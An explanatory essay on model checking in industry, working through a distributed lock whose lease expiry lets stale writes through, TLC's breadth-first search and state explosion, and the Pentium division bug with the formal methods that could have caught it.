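# Industrial model checking and the design bugs that testing missed

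## What model checking does, and why tests can pass over a design bug

Model checking is an automatic method for finding errors in the design of hardware and software. An engineer writes a precise description of what a design allows to happen and a requirement it must meet. A program called the model checker then searches every situation the described design can reach for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it prints a sequence of events that leads there. Otherwise, the requirement holds for the design as described. Merz (2008) dates the first publications on the method to 1981, one by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson and the other by Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis. Model checking is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a design meets a stated requirement. Other branches include symbolic simulation and theorem proving.

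Chip makers took up these methods on a large scale after 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide certain numbers wrongly. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used model checking since 2011 on the systems that store and copy customers' data. Advocates in both industries say the method finds serious bugs that reviews and tests miss. How well the evidence supports this claim, and whether the method could also catch rare failures of AI systems, depends a good deal on what the search covers.

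### A lock with a time limit

Two client programs, A and B, run on different computers and write to the same storage. A client must acquire a lock before it writes, and only one client can hold the lock at a time. The lock expires after a set time so that a client that crashes while holding it doesn't shut the other out forever. Just before writing, a client checks in a separate step that it still holds the lock. The example follows Kleppmann (2016), who used it to criticise Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis database.

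A model checker needs the design written as a specification, a precise description of the system and its environment. The specification lists the variables, their starting values, and the steps that can change them. A *state* is one set of values for all the variables. Here it records who has the lock, how far each client has got, and what has reached storage. A *step* takes the system from one state to another, such as when A acquires the lock or the lock expires. A *trace* is a sequence of steps that the system can take from its starting state. A and B run at the same time, so their steps can happen in many different orders. Each order, including any failures and recoveries, is an *interleaving*.

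A few rules keep the example small. Each client acquires the lock at most once, and only when the lock is free. A client stops without writing if its check shows that it no longer holds the lock. The lock becomes free again only by expiring, which can happen at any moment after a client acquires it. This covers every case in which time runs out while a client is idle or a message is in transit, so the engineer doesn't need to model clocks or specify how long anything takes.

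Model checking also requires a *property*, a precise statement of what must hold. Safety properties concern what must never happen, and liveness properties what must eventually happen. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each: the system never loses or corrupts committed data, and it eventually responds to every request. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial for Leslie Lamport's specification language TLA+, explains that a finite trace is enough to refute a safety property. Refuting a liveness property takes a trace that ends in a loop, which repeats forever without the promised event happening.

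The lock's time limit allows progress but also causes the problem. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (2025) specifies such locks in FizzBee, a new language with its own model checker. FizzBee assumes by default that a process can crash after any statement. When the lock never expired, the checker reported a deadlock because one process could take the lock and crash, leaving nothing able to free it. Adding a time limit removed the deadlock but let two processes both act as the holder.

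For A and B, the safety property is that a write by an earlier holder never lands after a write by a later one. A checker handles this most easily as an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every reachable state. It tests an invariant on one state at a time, so each state must contain everything the condition refers to. The specification therefore numbers the acquisitions, 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and records the acquisition number of the last write to storage and the highest acquisition number of any write so far. The property holds as long as these two numbers are equal. The following trace violates the property.

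| Step | Lock | Client A | Client B | Last write | Highest write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | free | idle | idle | 0 | 0 |
| 1. A acquires (number 1) | A | has acquired | idle | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A checks | A | ready to write | idle | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The lock expires | free | ready to write | idle | 0 | 0 |
| 4. B acquires (number 2) | B | ready to write | has acquired | 0 | 0 |
| 5. B checks | B | ready to write | ready to write | 0 | 0 |
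| 6. B writes | B | ready to write | finished | 2 | 2 |
| 7. A writes | B | finished | finished | 1 | 2 |

A trace from the checker that ends in a violation of a property, like this one, is a *counterexample*. In a running system, this one would occur if A paused between its check and its write. Kleppmann mentions garbage collection, the automatic clean-up of memory, which has sometimes halted programs for several minutes. Moving the check closer to the write doesn't fix the bug, because the pause can still fall between them. A program that never pauses can have the same problem, because the network can delay its write. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. The developers of etcd, a data store that other systems use for coordination, publish two small programs that reproduce it.

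### Correct code for a faulty design

The seven-step trace shows a *design bug*, an error in the intended design that correct code reproduces. The designer meant each client to check and then write, and each client does so. If the programmers had forgotten the check, or had compared the wrong names in it, the code would have departed from the design. That would have been a coding error, and a test in which the lock expires before the check would have exposed it.

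Newcombe and colleagues report that some of the more subtle and dangerous bugs at AWS were of this kind, and that testing the code was inadequate for finding them because the code can reach an astronomical number of states. A reviewer who compares the code with the design will miss such a bug because the two agree. A test of the lock passes unless it happens to delay A between two neighbouring instructions, for longer than the lock lasts, while B acquires the lock, checks and writes. An engineer could write a test that forces this exact order of events, but would first have to think of that order, and so would find the bug before writing the test.

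The AWS engineers attribute the problem to ordinary design habits. A designer starts with the case in which nothing fails, then asks what might go wrong and adds protection against scenarios suggested by experience. The designer almost always stops well before reaching the rare combinations of events, because there are too many to imagine. An engineer writing a specification instead states what must go right and lists the individual events that the environment can produce, such as network errors, crashes, restarts, disk faults and operators' actions. The checker then combines these events.

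Model checking needs a description of the design that is both short and precise. *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* (Lamport, 2018) reports that the AWS engineers wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred precise lines, because finished code is unambiguous but has an overwhelming amount of detail. Ordinary design documents are short enough, but they are often ambiguous and tend to omit details that matter here, such as partial failures and which operations happen in a single step. Because the checker examines the design and not the code, a clean result applies only to the design. The AWS engineers say they do not know whether their code implements the design they checked.

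### The repair, and a property it does not satisfy

Kleppmann's remedy is to have storage check the numbers, which engineers call fencing tokens. The lock service issues a higher number with each acquisition, the client sends its number with every write, and storage rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In the trace above, steps 1 to 6 are unchanged. At step 7, A's write arrives with number 1, but storage has already received number 2, so it rejects the write, and last and highest stay equal.

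A checker finds no violation in the repaired design, and a short argument shows why this holds for any number of clients. Storage accepts a write only if its number is at least as high as every earlier one, so the last accepted write always has the highest number. This is a small proof by invariant, a kind of reasoning that theorem proving applies at scale. It assumes that the numbers rise and that storage never loses the highest one. If the specification also allows storage to restart and forget that number, the bad write can get through again after eight steps, with the restart between B's write and A's. Someone who knows the storage system has to decide whether the specification should include such a restart.

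A stricter property is that only the current lock holder may write. The repaired design violates it in four steps: A acquires the lock, A checks the lock, the lock expires, and A writes. Storage still accepts the write because B has not written anything, so storage has received no higher number. The engineer has to decide whether the application needs this property or only the weaker one, which the design satisfies.

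A Surfing Complexity post describes the same problem with a related requirement, that two processes must never work on the shared resource at the same time. The blogger added rising numbers to his FizzBee specification, and the checker still reported a violation. The process with the lower number can reach the resource just before the one with the higher number, so that their work overlaps. Kleppmann, when asked, agreed that the numbers do not prevent this. The blogger had read Kleppmann's article years earlier but did not notice the gap until he tried to specify the algorithm. A reader objected in the comments that the resource still handles the holders' requests in the right order, which is the purpose of the numbers. The reader was right about the order, but the processes can still overlap. That may not matter for a file that each writer replaces as a whole, but it is dangerous for machinery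 that two programs must not drive at once.

### Searching outward from the start

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, finds such traces by breadth-first search. It records every state it has seen and keeps a queue of states whose successors, the states reachable in one step, it has not yet computed (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999, *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*).

1. TLC generates every initial state, checks each against the invariant, and enters them in the record and the queue.
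2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and generates all its successors.
3. It looks each successor up in the record and drops any that it has seen before.
4. It checks each new state against the invariant. If the invariant fails, TLC reports a counterexample.
5. Otherwise it enters the new state in the record, with a pointer to the state it came from, and puts it at the back of the queue. Then it returns to the second point, until the queue is empty.

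TLC also reports a deadlock when a state has no successor, unless the user turns this check off, for example because the clients are meant to finish.

The lock without the repair has 75 reachable states under the rules above, few enough to count by hand. One is the starting state, and two are one step away, since either client can acquire the lock first. At distances two to six there are 4, 8, 10, 16 and 18 states, all of which satisfy the property. The 12 states seven steps away include the one at the bottom of the table and its mirror image, in which A and B have swapped roles. The last 4 states are eight steps away. Because A and B are interchangeable, users can declare this symmetry in TLC so that it explores only one state of each mirrored pair, which would reduce the 75 states to 38.

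The first counterexample that TLC finds is also a shortest one. New states join the back of the queue, so TLC checks every state at one distance from the start before any state farther away. If it finds a violation at distance seven, there was none at distance six or less, and the pointers lead back to the start along a path of exactly seven steps. The engineer who has to understand the bug therefore gets a trace with no irrelevant detours. According to Yu and colleagues, this guarantee holds when TLC runs as a single worker thread. Parallel threads can get ahead of one another.

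To save space, the record holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, a number that TLC computes from the state's contents, instead of the whole state. When TLC finds a violation, it follows the pointers back through the fingerprints and then reruns the search along that path to recover the actual states. If two different states had the same fingerprint, TLC would treat the second as already visited and would not search beyond it. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any such clash is roughly the square of the number of states divided by 2 to the power of 65, which is about four in a million for a search of 12 million states and about 2 per cent for 900 million. Even then, a clash hides a bug only if every route to the bug leads through the lost state. TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* still describes a breadth-first search with a queue and sets of fingerprints.

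### Many orders, fewer states

The third point of the procedure, dropping states that TLC has seen before, looks like housekeeping. Without it the search would be hopeless.

Two processes that each run ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, which is the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty places in the sequence belong to the first process. Three processes of ten steps each can interleave in 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) ways, or about 5.55 trillion. A tester who ran a million orders every second would need more than two months to try them all, assuming the tester could control the order.

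But what a system can do next depends only on its current state, so the checker needs to explore what follows each state only once. In the lock example, A can write and then lose the lock, or lose the lock and then write. Both traces reach the same state after four steps, with the lock free, A finished, and write number 1 in storage. If the steps of the two ten-step processes do not affect each other, a state is just the number of steps each process has completed, from zero to ten. That makes 11 × 11 = 121 states, compared with 184,756 interleavings. Three such processes have 1,331 states, compared with 5.55 trillion interleavings. Processes that share data have more states because the order of their steps can affect the data, but there are usually still far fewer states than interleavings.

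The stricter property, "only the current holder writes", holds in one of the two lock traces above and fails in the other, but both traces end in the same state, so the checker merges them. To check this property, the specification needs an extra variable that records at each write whether the writer held the lock. The two traces then end in different states, and the search gets larger. Every detail that an engineer adds to a specification, for a property or for realism, can multiply the states in this way.

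The main obstacle to model checking is the growth in the number of states, usually called *state explosion*. Each additional ten-step process multiplies the count by eleven, so eight processes have about 214 million states between them and nine have about 2.4 billion. In a circuit, each additional bit of storage doubles the count. Tripakis (2019), in the university lecture *State explosion*, starts with ten flip-flops, circuit elements that store one bit each. They have 1,024 possible states, which a checker can handle easily. The smallest cache in a common Intel processor holds 64 kilobytes, so it has 2 to the power of more than half a million possible states, a number with over 150,000 digits. Tripakis calls state explosion the number one problem in formal verification and says it is still unsolved, but adds that many clever ideas have made the situation much better than it was forty years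 earlier.

### Checking two or three of everything

Most designs of interest have no fixed size. A protocol should work for any number of computers, with message queues of any length, but TLC cannot search an infinite set of states. The engineer therefore chooses a small instance, which TLC searches completely. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a separate file sets the number of processors to three and limits each message queue to three entries.

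Real instances have been about as small. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, Lamport, Matthews and colleagues describe work on the Alpha 21364 processor's cache-coherence protocol, which keeps several processors' copies of the same memory in agreement. The largest instance that TLC could feasibly check had three processors, a single line of cache and two possible data values. It had about 12 million distinct states and at first took several days to check. Computers have become much larger and faster since then, around 2002, but this helps less than one might expect because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes. If each process has eleven possible positions, a machine that can handle eleven times as many states has room for only one more process.

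Engineers settle for checking small instances because they believe that most bugs show up in them, a belief called the small-scope hypothesis. In *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, Momtahan treats it as an assumption that one would like to rely on less. Alloy is another specification language, and its tool searches all cases up to a size that the user sets. Momtahan notes that for some formulas there is a threshold size at which finding no counterexample means that none exists at any size. In other cases, engineers can rely only on experience.

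Small instances have mostly been enough to expose design bugs. The lock bug needs only two clients that each acquire the lock once. Yu and colleagues could exhaustively check one specification of the Alpha processors' memory rules only for two processors making at most one request each, but that search still led to the discovery of an error. Some bugs need larger instances, however. Before TLC existed, Lamport and colleagues found one in the coherence protocol of an earlier Alpha multiprocessor while writing a proof by hand. The simplest scenario that showed the bug took four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They believed that only a proof could have found it, because an instance large enough to contain it would have had too many states to check exhaustively. On a later project, for systems built around Intel's Itanium processor, the design again seemed to need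 at least four processors for anything interesting to happen. That was too many to check exhaustively, so the team had TLC generate random traces of larger instances. The traces were useful, but they lacked the completeness that distinguishes model checking from testing.

When a search of a small instance finds no bug, the result is exact for that instance but an educated guess for larger ones. A counterexample found in a small instance also applies to any larger system that can do everything the small one does. For example, if two clients can corrupt the storage, a thousand clients can too.

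### Improbable, and seven steps away

TLC does not take into account how likely a step is. After A checks the lock, the specification allows either the lock to expire or A to write, and TLC explores both. In a data centre, the lock might expire before the write only once in a billion times, but the specification does not include that probability.

According to *eXplode* (Yang, Sar and Engler, 2006), the main advantage of model checking over ordinary testing is that it makes rare events as probable as common ones, which quickly drives a system into corner cases. The paper's tool, also called eXplode, applied ideas from model checking directly to running file systems, databases and other storage software. One example is the Linux kernel's memory allocation function. Code that calls this function must handle failure, but the function hardly ever fails in practice, so ordinary tests seldom exercise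 that code. For each call, eXplode explores both a branch in which the allocation succeeds and one in which it fails.

Suppose that once in a billion writes under the lock, a long enough pause falls between the check and the write while B is ready to step in. A million test runs would then have about a one in a thousand chance of triggering the bug. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that S3, Amazon's storage service, regularly handled 1.1 million requests per second. If each request were a write under such a lock, the bug would occur about every fifteen minutes. The model checker reaches it after at most 75 states. The AWS engineers found one bug whose shortest trace ran to 35 steps. They say that the improbability of such a chain of events doesn't protect a system from it, and that people are poor judges of how rare "extremely rare" is at this scale.

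A bug is harder for a breadth-first search to reach the farther it is from the start and the more states lie nearer. A counter that overflows after about 4.3 billion ordinary requests, for example, would certainly overflow within 70 minutes at S3's rate, but the overflow is billions of steps from the start, far beyond what the search can cover. An engineer can bring it within reach by specifying a counter that overflows at three, but only if they suspect the problem and think to do so.

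Because model checking ignores probability, a counterexample also comes with no estimate of how often it will occur. Engineers can disagree about whether one matters, as they did over the Redlock locking algorithm. Kleppmann argued that Redlock is safe only if network delays, pauses and clock errors all stay within known limits that are small compared with the lifetime of a lock. He granted that in a well-run data centre they do so most of the time. He thought that was good enough for a lock that only saves two machines from doing the same work, where an occasional failure might mean perhaps a few cents of wasted computing or a duplicate email, but not for a lock that protects data. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock, published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann replied that it made some good points but did not change his conclusions. A model checker could not have settled the disagreement.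 It can show what follows if a pause outlasts the lock, but it cannot show whether pauses that long occur or how much harm one would do, because those depend on the data centre and the application.

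## The Pentium division bug and the checks that could have caught it

In December 1994, Intel and IBM also disputed how often a fault in the Pentium processor would occur and whether it mattered. Intel had released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division than its predecessor, the 486. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia who was summing the reciprocals of twin primes, noticed that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers got it right. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024), Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. Newspapers and talk shows covered the story, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

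The Pentium bug depended on rare data values. The divider runs one fixed sequence of steps, so the same two numbers give the same wrong answer every time. The lock with a time limit, by contrast, fails only when events occur in an unlucky order. Tests cannot cover every possible order of events or every input value. The Pentium bug illustrates only the problem with input values, so it is not evidence of how well a checker explores the orderings of concurrent events.

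### Division with negative digits

Long division produces the quotient one digit at a time. At each step the divider multiplies the new digit by the divisor, subtracts the product from what is left of the dividend (the *partial remainder*), and shifts the result up one place. The 486 did this in binary and got one bit of quotient per step. The Pentium works in base 4 and gets two. Its method goes by the name SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. With *p* for the partial remainder, *d* for the divisor and *q* for the digit, each step computes

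new *p* = 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*).

Ordinary base 4 uses the digits 0 to 3. SRT uses −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was too large. For this to work, the partial remainder *p* must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor *d* (Edelman, 1997, *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*). A quotient digit *q* keeps it there if *q* × *d* is within 2/3 × *d* of *p*. The digit 2 is valid when *p*/*d* is between 4/3 and 8/3, the digit 1 between 1/3 and 5/3, and the digit 0 between −2/3 and 2/3. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so if *p* is half of *d*, the divider can reach 1/2 by choosing either 0 and then 2 (0 + 2/4) or 1 and then −2 (1 − 2/4).

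However, the ranges for 0 and 2 do not overlap. If the divider uses 0 where only 2 is valid, the remainder leaves the permitted interval, and later digits cannot correct the error, because even an endless run of 2s adds up to only 8/3. Edelman calls the idea that SRT can correct such errors a popular misconception.

Since each quotient digit only has to be close, the divider can look it up using approximate values of the divisor and the partial remainder. The Pentium's table uses the four bits of the divisor after the leading 1 and seven bits of the partial remainder, which give its value in steps of 1/8. These eleven bits give 2,048 entries. Many entries correspond to remainders too large to occur, and Intel filled those with 0.

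Carrying digits through a long addition is slow, so the divider keeps the partial remainder as two numbers that it has not yet added together. For the lookup, it adds only their leading bits. Because it truncates both numbers before adding them, the index can be one cell, or 1/8, lower than the true remainder would give, and a correct table has to allow for this.

### Nine lookups to a wrong answer

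Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, reconstructed the Pentium's divider from wrong answers that users had posted online. In *Re: Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!*, Coe (1994) reported a much larger error than Nicely's, in the division 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct quotient is 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gives 1.33373907. Multiplying the faulty quotient by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

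The hardware first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2. The dividend becomes 1.000365 and the divisor 1.4999995, which in binary is 1.0111 followed by a row of ones. The remainder must stay within 8/3 times the divisor, which is just under 4. With the thresholds Edelman gives for this column of the table, the division goes as follows.

| Lookup | Partial remainder | Digit from the table | Valid digit |
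|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 | −1 or 0 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0 | 2 |

The trouble begins at the seventh lookup, where the remainder is −0.5036. The correct cell starts at −0.625 and holds 0, but the index is one cell low, at −0.75, and that cell holds −1. Both digits are valid, but 0 would have made the next remainder about −2, well inside its range, while −1 makes it 3.9857, at the edge. The eighth index is also one cell low, but its cell still holds a correct digit, 2. The ninth index is 3.875, and that cell holds 0 instead of 2.

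With nothing subtracted, the remainder quadruples to 15.77. The hardware can represent only values from −8 to just under 8, so 15.77 wraps around to −0.23, and the remaining steps divide the wrong number. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, first published in 1995, Pratt (2005) works out the effect of this wrap-around for each faulty column. Here the wrap-around removes 16 from the remainder, equivalent to 4 before the shift. Eight shifts have already taken place, so this is equivalent to reducing the scaled dividend by 4/4⁸. Multiplying by 2²² to undo the scaling gives a loss of exactly 256.

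Few divisions give a larger error than this one. Edelman proves that the bug can't affect any lookup before the ninth, so the first eight quotient digits are always correct.

### A copying error or a mathematical one

Intel explained the cause in a white paper of 30 November 1994, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to the passage Shirriff quotes, engineers generated the table and then wrote a script to load it into the circuit that holds it, but an error in the script left out a few entries, five by Intel's count. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, quoted the assembly-language programmer Mike Schmit, who said that the error was not a conceptual design error and did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers.

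Shirriff came to a different conclusion in December 2024, after reading the table off the silicon with a microscope. He found 16 entries that wrongly held 0, the top one in each of the table's 16 columns, all resulting from a single mistake. The region for the digit 2 has to extend up to the line *p* = 8/3 *d*. Because the table index can come out low, a designer must lower some of the boundary lines by 1/8. This line has to stay in place, since lowering it cuts off cells that a legal remainder can reach. In the Pentium, the edge of the region follows the lowered line exactly. Eleven of the 16 wrong entries are harmless. Where two digits are valid, the Pentium's table always holds the larger one, which happens to keep remainders away from the edge, so no division ever reaches those eleven.

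A faulty copying script would be unlikely to drop exactly the top entry of every column. Pratt had already suspected the wrongly lowered line from the pattern of errors alone. Specialists make this mistake too. Coe pointed out to another researcher that a table in a well-known computer architecture textbook contained the same basic error. Shirriff thinks that Intel's "script" may have been the program that calculated the table, which would make Intel's statement technically true but misleading. That is a guess about events inside Intel, but the table's contents have been observed, and they fit a mathematical error far better than a copying error.

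Robert Colwell, who led the design of Intel's next processor, gave a third explanation. He said that late in the project, engineers relied on a faulty proof to shrink a table inherited from the 486, and the testers trusted the proof. Shirriff rejects this because the 486 had no such table and the Pentium's circuit still had eight unused rows, which anyone trying to save space could have removed.

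Which version is right determines which checks could have caught the bug. If a script dropped entries, engineers could have found the omission by comparing the circuit with their own table. On Shirriff's reading, the table itself was wrong, so the circuit matched it and the comparison would have passed. The Pentium also has a built-in test that runs through all 2,048 entries and condenses the results into a checksum. The test catches manufacturing faults, but it could not catch this bug because every cell held the value that Intel intended.

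Intel's engineers repaired the table by filling all the unused cells with 2 instead of correcting individual cells. This simplified the table, removing the faulty boundary and about a third of the circuit's terms.

### Late rather than blind

Only about one random pair of numbers in 9 billion triggers the bug, even though five of the 2,048 cells are harmful. Edelman shows that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the fifth to tenth bits after the divisor's binary point are all ones. If Intel had run 100 million random divisions before release, it would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing an error. Shirriff estimates that if all 16 cells had been easy to reach, perhaps one division in a thousand would have gone wrong, and Intel would have noticed before shipping.

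Tests that engineers write by hand can do worse than random ones. A thorough set of tests is commonly expected to exercise every part of a system, but Pratt argues that engineers will not try to write a test for a table entry they believe no division can reach. If they are wrong, their tests may miss the bug, whereas random tests do not depend on what the engineers believe. He adds that a hand-checked proof can make matters worse by making further checks seem unnecessary. Pratt infers this from the nature of the bug, not from Intel's test records. His argument fits if the designers drew the boundary in the wrong place and so thought the cells beyond it were unused, but not if the cells were lost through a copying error, since the designers would then have known they were needed.

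Intel's internal tests found the bug before Nicely did, in May 1994 according to Shirriff. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994), in the trade journal Microprocessor Report, gives the month as June. The chip had been on sale since the previous year. Intel judged the error trivial and quietly corrected the design for later chips.

Once Intel had real chips, random testing became a practical way to find the error. By Pratt's figures, a Pentium that does nothing but random divisions makes a mistake about every 75 minutes. Gwennap reports that Intel's own estimate of the error rate agreed with more than a trillion test cases, enough to produce over a hundred errors. Before manufacture, engineers had to simulate the circuit in software, which allows far fewer cases. Testing could therefore find the error, but late, which is expensive because nobody can patch a table in chips that customers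 have already bought.

A more targeted test, as well as formal verification, could have found the Pentium division bug sooner. In March 1995 the numerical analyst William Kahan published a tester for SRT dividers that picks numbers on and near the boundaries of the lookup table. Edelman describes it as a way to catch the bug directly. However, Kahan wrote the tester when everyone already knew where the bug was.

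### One error in 27,000 years, or in 24 days

Intel said an average spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days. Each company multiplied the chance that a division goes wrong by the number of divisions in a day.

Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely, which gives one error in 9 billion divisions, and that a user performs 1,000 divisions a day. At that rate an error would occur once in 9 million days, which is nearer 25,000 years than 27,000. IBM objected that numbers in spreadsheets are not random. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 should be 3, but rounding leaves a result with the long row of ones that puts a divisor at risk. From experiments with amounts in dollars and cents, IBM estimated that about one calculated divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, which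 gives one error in 100 million divisions. IBM also assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second and that a user recalculates for 15 minutes a day, for a total of 4.2 million divisions a day.

Exchanging the assumptions shows where the disagreement lies.

| | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| One error in 9 billion (Intel) | about 25,000 years | about 6 years |
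| One error in 100 million (IBM) | about 270 years | 24 days |

The chance of an error per division differs by a factor of 90 and the number of divisions by a factor of 4,200, so most of the gap comes from how much dividing people do.

Gwennap disputed that part of IBM's estimate. A spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and repeating a correct division cannot produce an error, so IBM's estimate would require a user to divide millions of different numbers every day. He also pointed out that IBM had left out whole numbers, which are very common and can't cause the error directly, and that IBM's processors competed with Intel's. He treated IBM's probability as an extreme upper bound and thought Intel's figure was reasonable, if a little long. But he expected an engineer whose programs perform 100 million divisions a day to get an error about every three months.

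The error rate still depends heavily on which numbers are divided. Pratt simulated a database that started with only ones and combined them by random arithmetic. It ran into the bug about once in 4 million divisions. When he subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers and then divided them, about one result in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. Those numbers are contrived, as Shirriff objects, but the rate is more than 20 million times Intel's figure.

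Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and believes that only Nicely noticed the bug in actual use. The lack of other sightings is limited evidence that errors were rare, because a wrong quotient comes with no warning and usually looks plausible. Still, if IBM's error rate had been typical, someone would probably have noticed the bug much earlier.

### Checking one step for all numbers

A proof that the divider works has to cover every pair of numbers. A state-by-state search like TLC's would never finish, because a single step of the division takes three 70-bit words as input, which allow about 2^210 combinations.

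Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, instead used *binary decision diagrams*, which represent functions of yes-or-no variables as graphs. Each node stands for one bit and has one branch for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at the function's value. If all paths take the bits in the same order and identical parts of the graph are merged, each function has exactly one diagram. Using a form of symbolic simulation, a program can build a circuit's diagram gate by gate, leaving the input bits as variables so that one calculation covers all possible inputs.

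The method works well as long as the diagrams stay small. Diagrams for adders stay small because a graph that processes two numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting from the low end, only has to track the carry. In multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, and the middle bits of the product depend on nearly all of these combinations. Hardly any parts of the graph are identical, so merging saves little, and the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Bryant puts the practical limit for multipliers at not much more than 16 bits. Theorists have proved a similar growth result for dividers.

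A single step of SRT division contains only a lookup, a shift and some additions, so Bryant checked one step. His specification says that if the old remainder is legal, two conditions must hold afterwards:

- the new remainder is legal too, so that −8*d* ≤ 3*p* ≤ 8*d*;
- the new remainder equals 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*).

If the first remainder is legal and every step preserves these conditions, they hold throughout the division. The same kind of invariant argument shows why numbered writes repair the lock. In the ninth step of the example above, the old remainder of 3.9427 is legal. With the digit 0, the second condition requires a new remainder of 15.77, which the first condition forbids.

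Bryant's circuit had about 1,100 logic gates, and the circuit that checked it had about 4,300. The check succeeded with a correct table and failed when he changed Intel's five entries from 2 to 0. Each check took about ten minutes on a workstation of the time. He then removed the table and had the program work out which digits each cell could hold, which took about two and a half minutes longer. The resulting table requires a 2 in the top cell of all 16 columns. His check would therefore have erred on the safer side for a designer by rejecting the eleven harmless omissions as well, since it covers every legal remainder, not only those a Pentium can reach.

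Bryant himself states most of the result's limits. Intel had published little about its circuit, so he built his own from Coe's reconstruction. He left out exponents and rounding, and had no reliable way to verify the checking circuit. He also knew what he was looking for, and concedes that an error is easy to identify once its location is known. But he argues that the same check would catch many other mistakes in a divider, and that it would take one person about a month and cost at most $20,000.

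### Checking whole words

Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, and Xudong Zhao addressed the complete sequence of steps. *Word Level Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke and Zhao, 1995) describes their method, which they presented with their co-author Khaira at the 1996 conference where Bryant's paper appeared.

The *hybrid decision diagrams* of Clarke and Zhao can represent a whole number instead of a single bit. A diagram with a separate endpoint for each value of a 70-bit word would be far too large, because it would need 2 to the power of 70 endpoints. Hybrid diagrams instead record, for each data bit, how much the result changes when that bit goes from 0 to 1. For a plain binary number, the change is the bit's fixed weight (1, 2, 4 and so on), whatever the other bits are, so the diagram needs only about one node per bit. The diagrams branch in the ordinary way for the control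 signals that direct the circuit from one stage of its work to the next. An earlier kind of diagram, by Bryant and a colleague, also used weights but could not handle inequalities, such as the condition that the Pentium violated.

Clarke and Zhao built these diagrams into an existing model checker, SMV, so that a property could be an equation or an inequality between words. They applied it to a division circuit with five control states, for stages such as loading the numbers and repeating the main step. They proved that the quotient so far times the divisor, plus the remainder, always equals the suitably shifted dividend, and that the remainder always stays within the legal range, which is Bryant's first condition. The circuits they checked had more than 600 yes-or-no state variables in total, more than SMV had ever handled. The model checker covered the circuit's operation from start to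 finish, whereas Bryant had to argue outside his program that correct steps make a correct division.

They did not check the Pentium either, only a circuit that used the same algorithm. Their method needed circuits that keep exact values, because rounding makes the functions irregular and the diagrams are then likely to grow too large again. So neither project proved that a divider returns the correctly rounded answer that the standard for computer arithmetic requires, but both covered the part of the calculation where the Pentium went wrong.

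### Research that came before the bug

Methods that could have caught the bug were already under development, partly at Intel's expense, when Intel shipped the faulty chip. The dates therefore do not support the simplest account, that the bug caused chip makers to adopt formal verification. O'Leary (2016), an Intel engineer, says in the slides *Chips with Confidence* that Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry body that pays for university research, funded work by Clarke and Bryant in 1990–1994, including hybrid diagrams and word-level model checking. Clarke and Zhao acknowledge a contract from the same corporation.

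The bug probably made Intel more interested in such checks. According to O'Leary's slides, Intel formed its own research group for formal verification in early 1995, at about the time it announced the $475 million charge. The group demonstrated word-level model checking by the middle of that year, and in 1995 and 1996 it used the method on parts of the Pentium Pro's arithmetic unit. O'Leary lists these events in order but doesn't say that one caused the next, and the slides are an employee's summary from some twenty years later. The researchers' papers are firmer evidence. Bryant writes that most people in verification had neglected arithmetic circuits because designers were confident they could find errors by simulation, and that the Pentium had shown they were wrong.

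The bug gave advocates of formal verification an actual figure for the cost of a missed error, which they could only guess at before 1994. Bryant could then compare $20,000 with $475 million, and O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that estimated a similar error would cost $12 billion at the sales volumes of that time. Intel went on to make formal checks a routine part of designing its arithmetic circuits.

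## What chip makers' bug counts show

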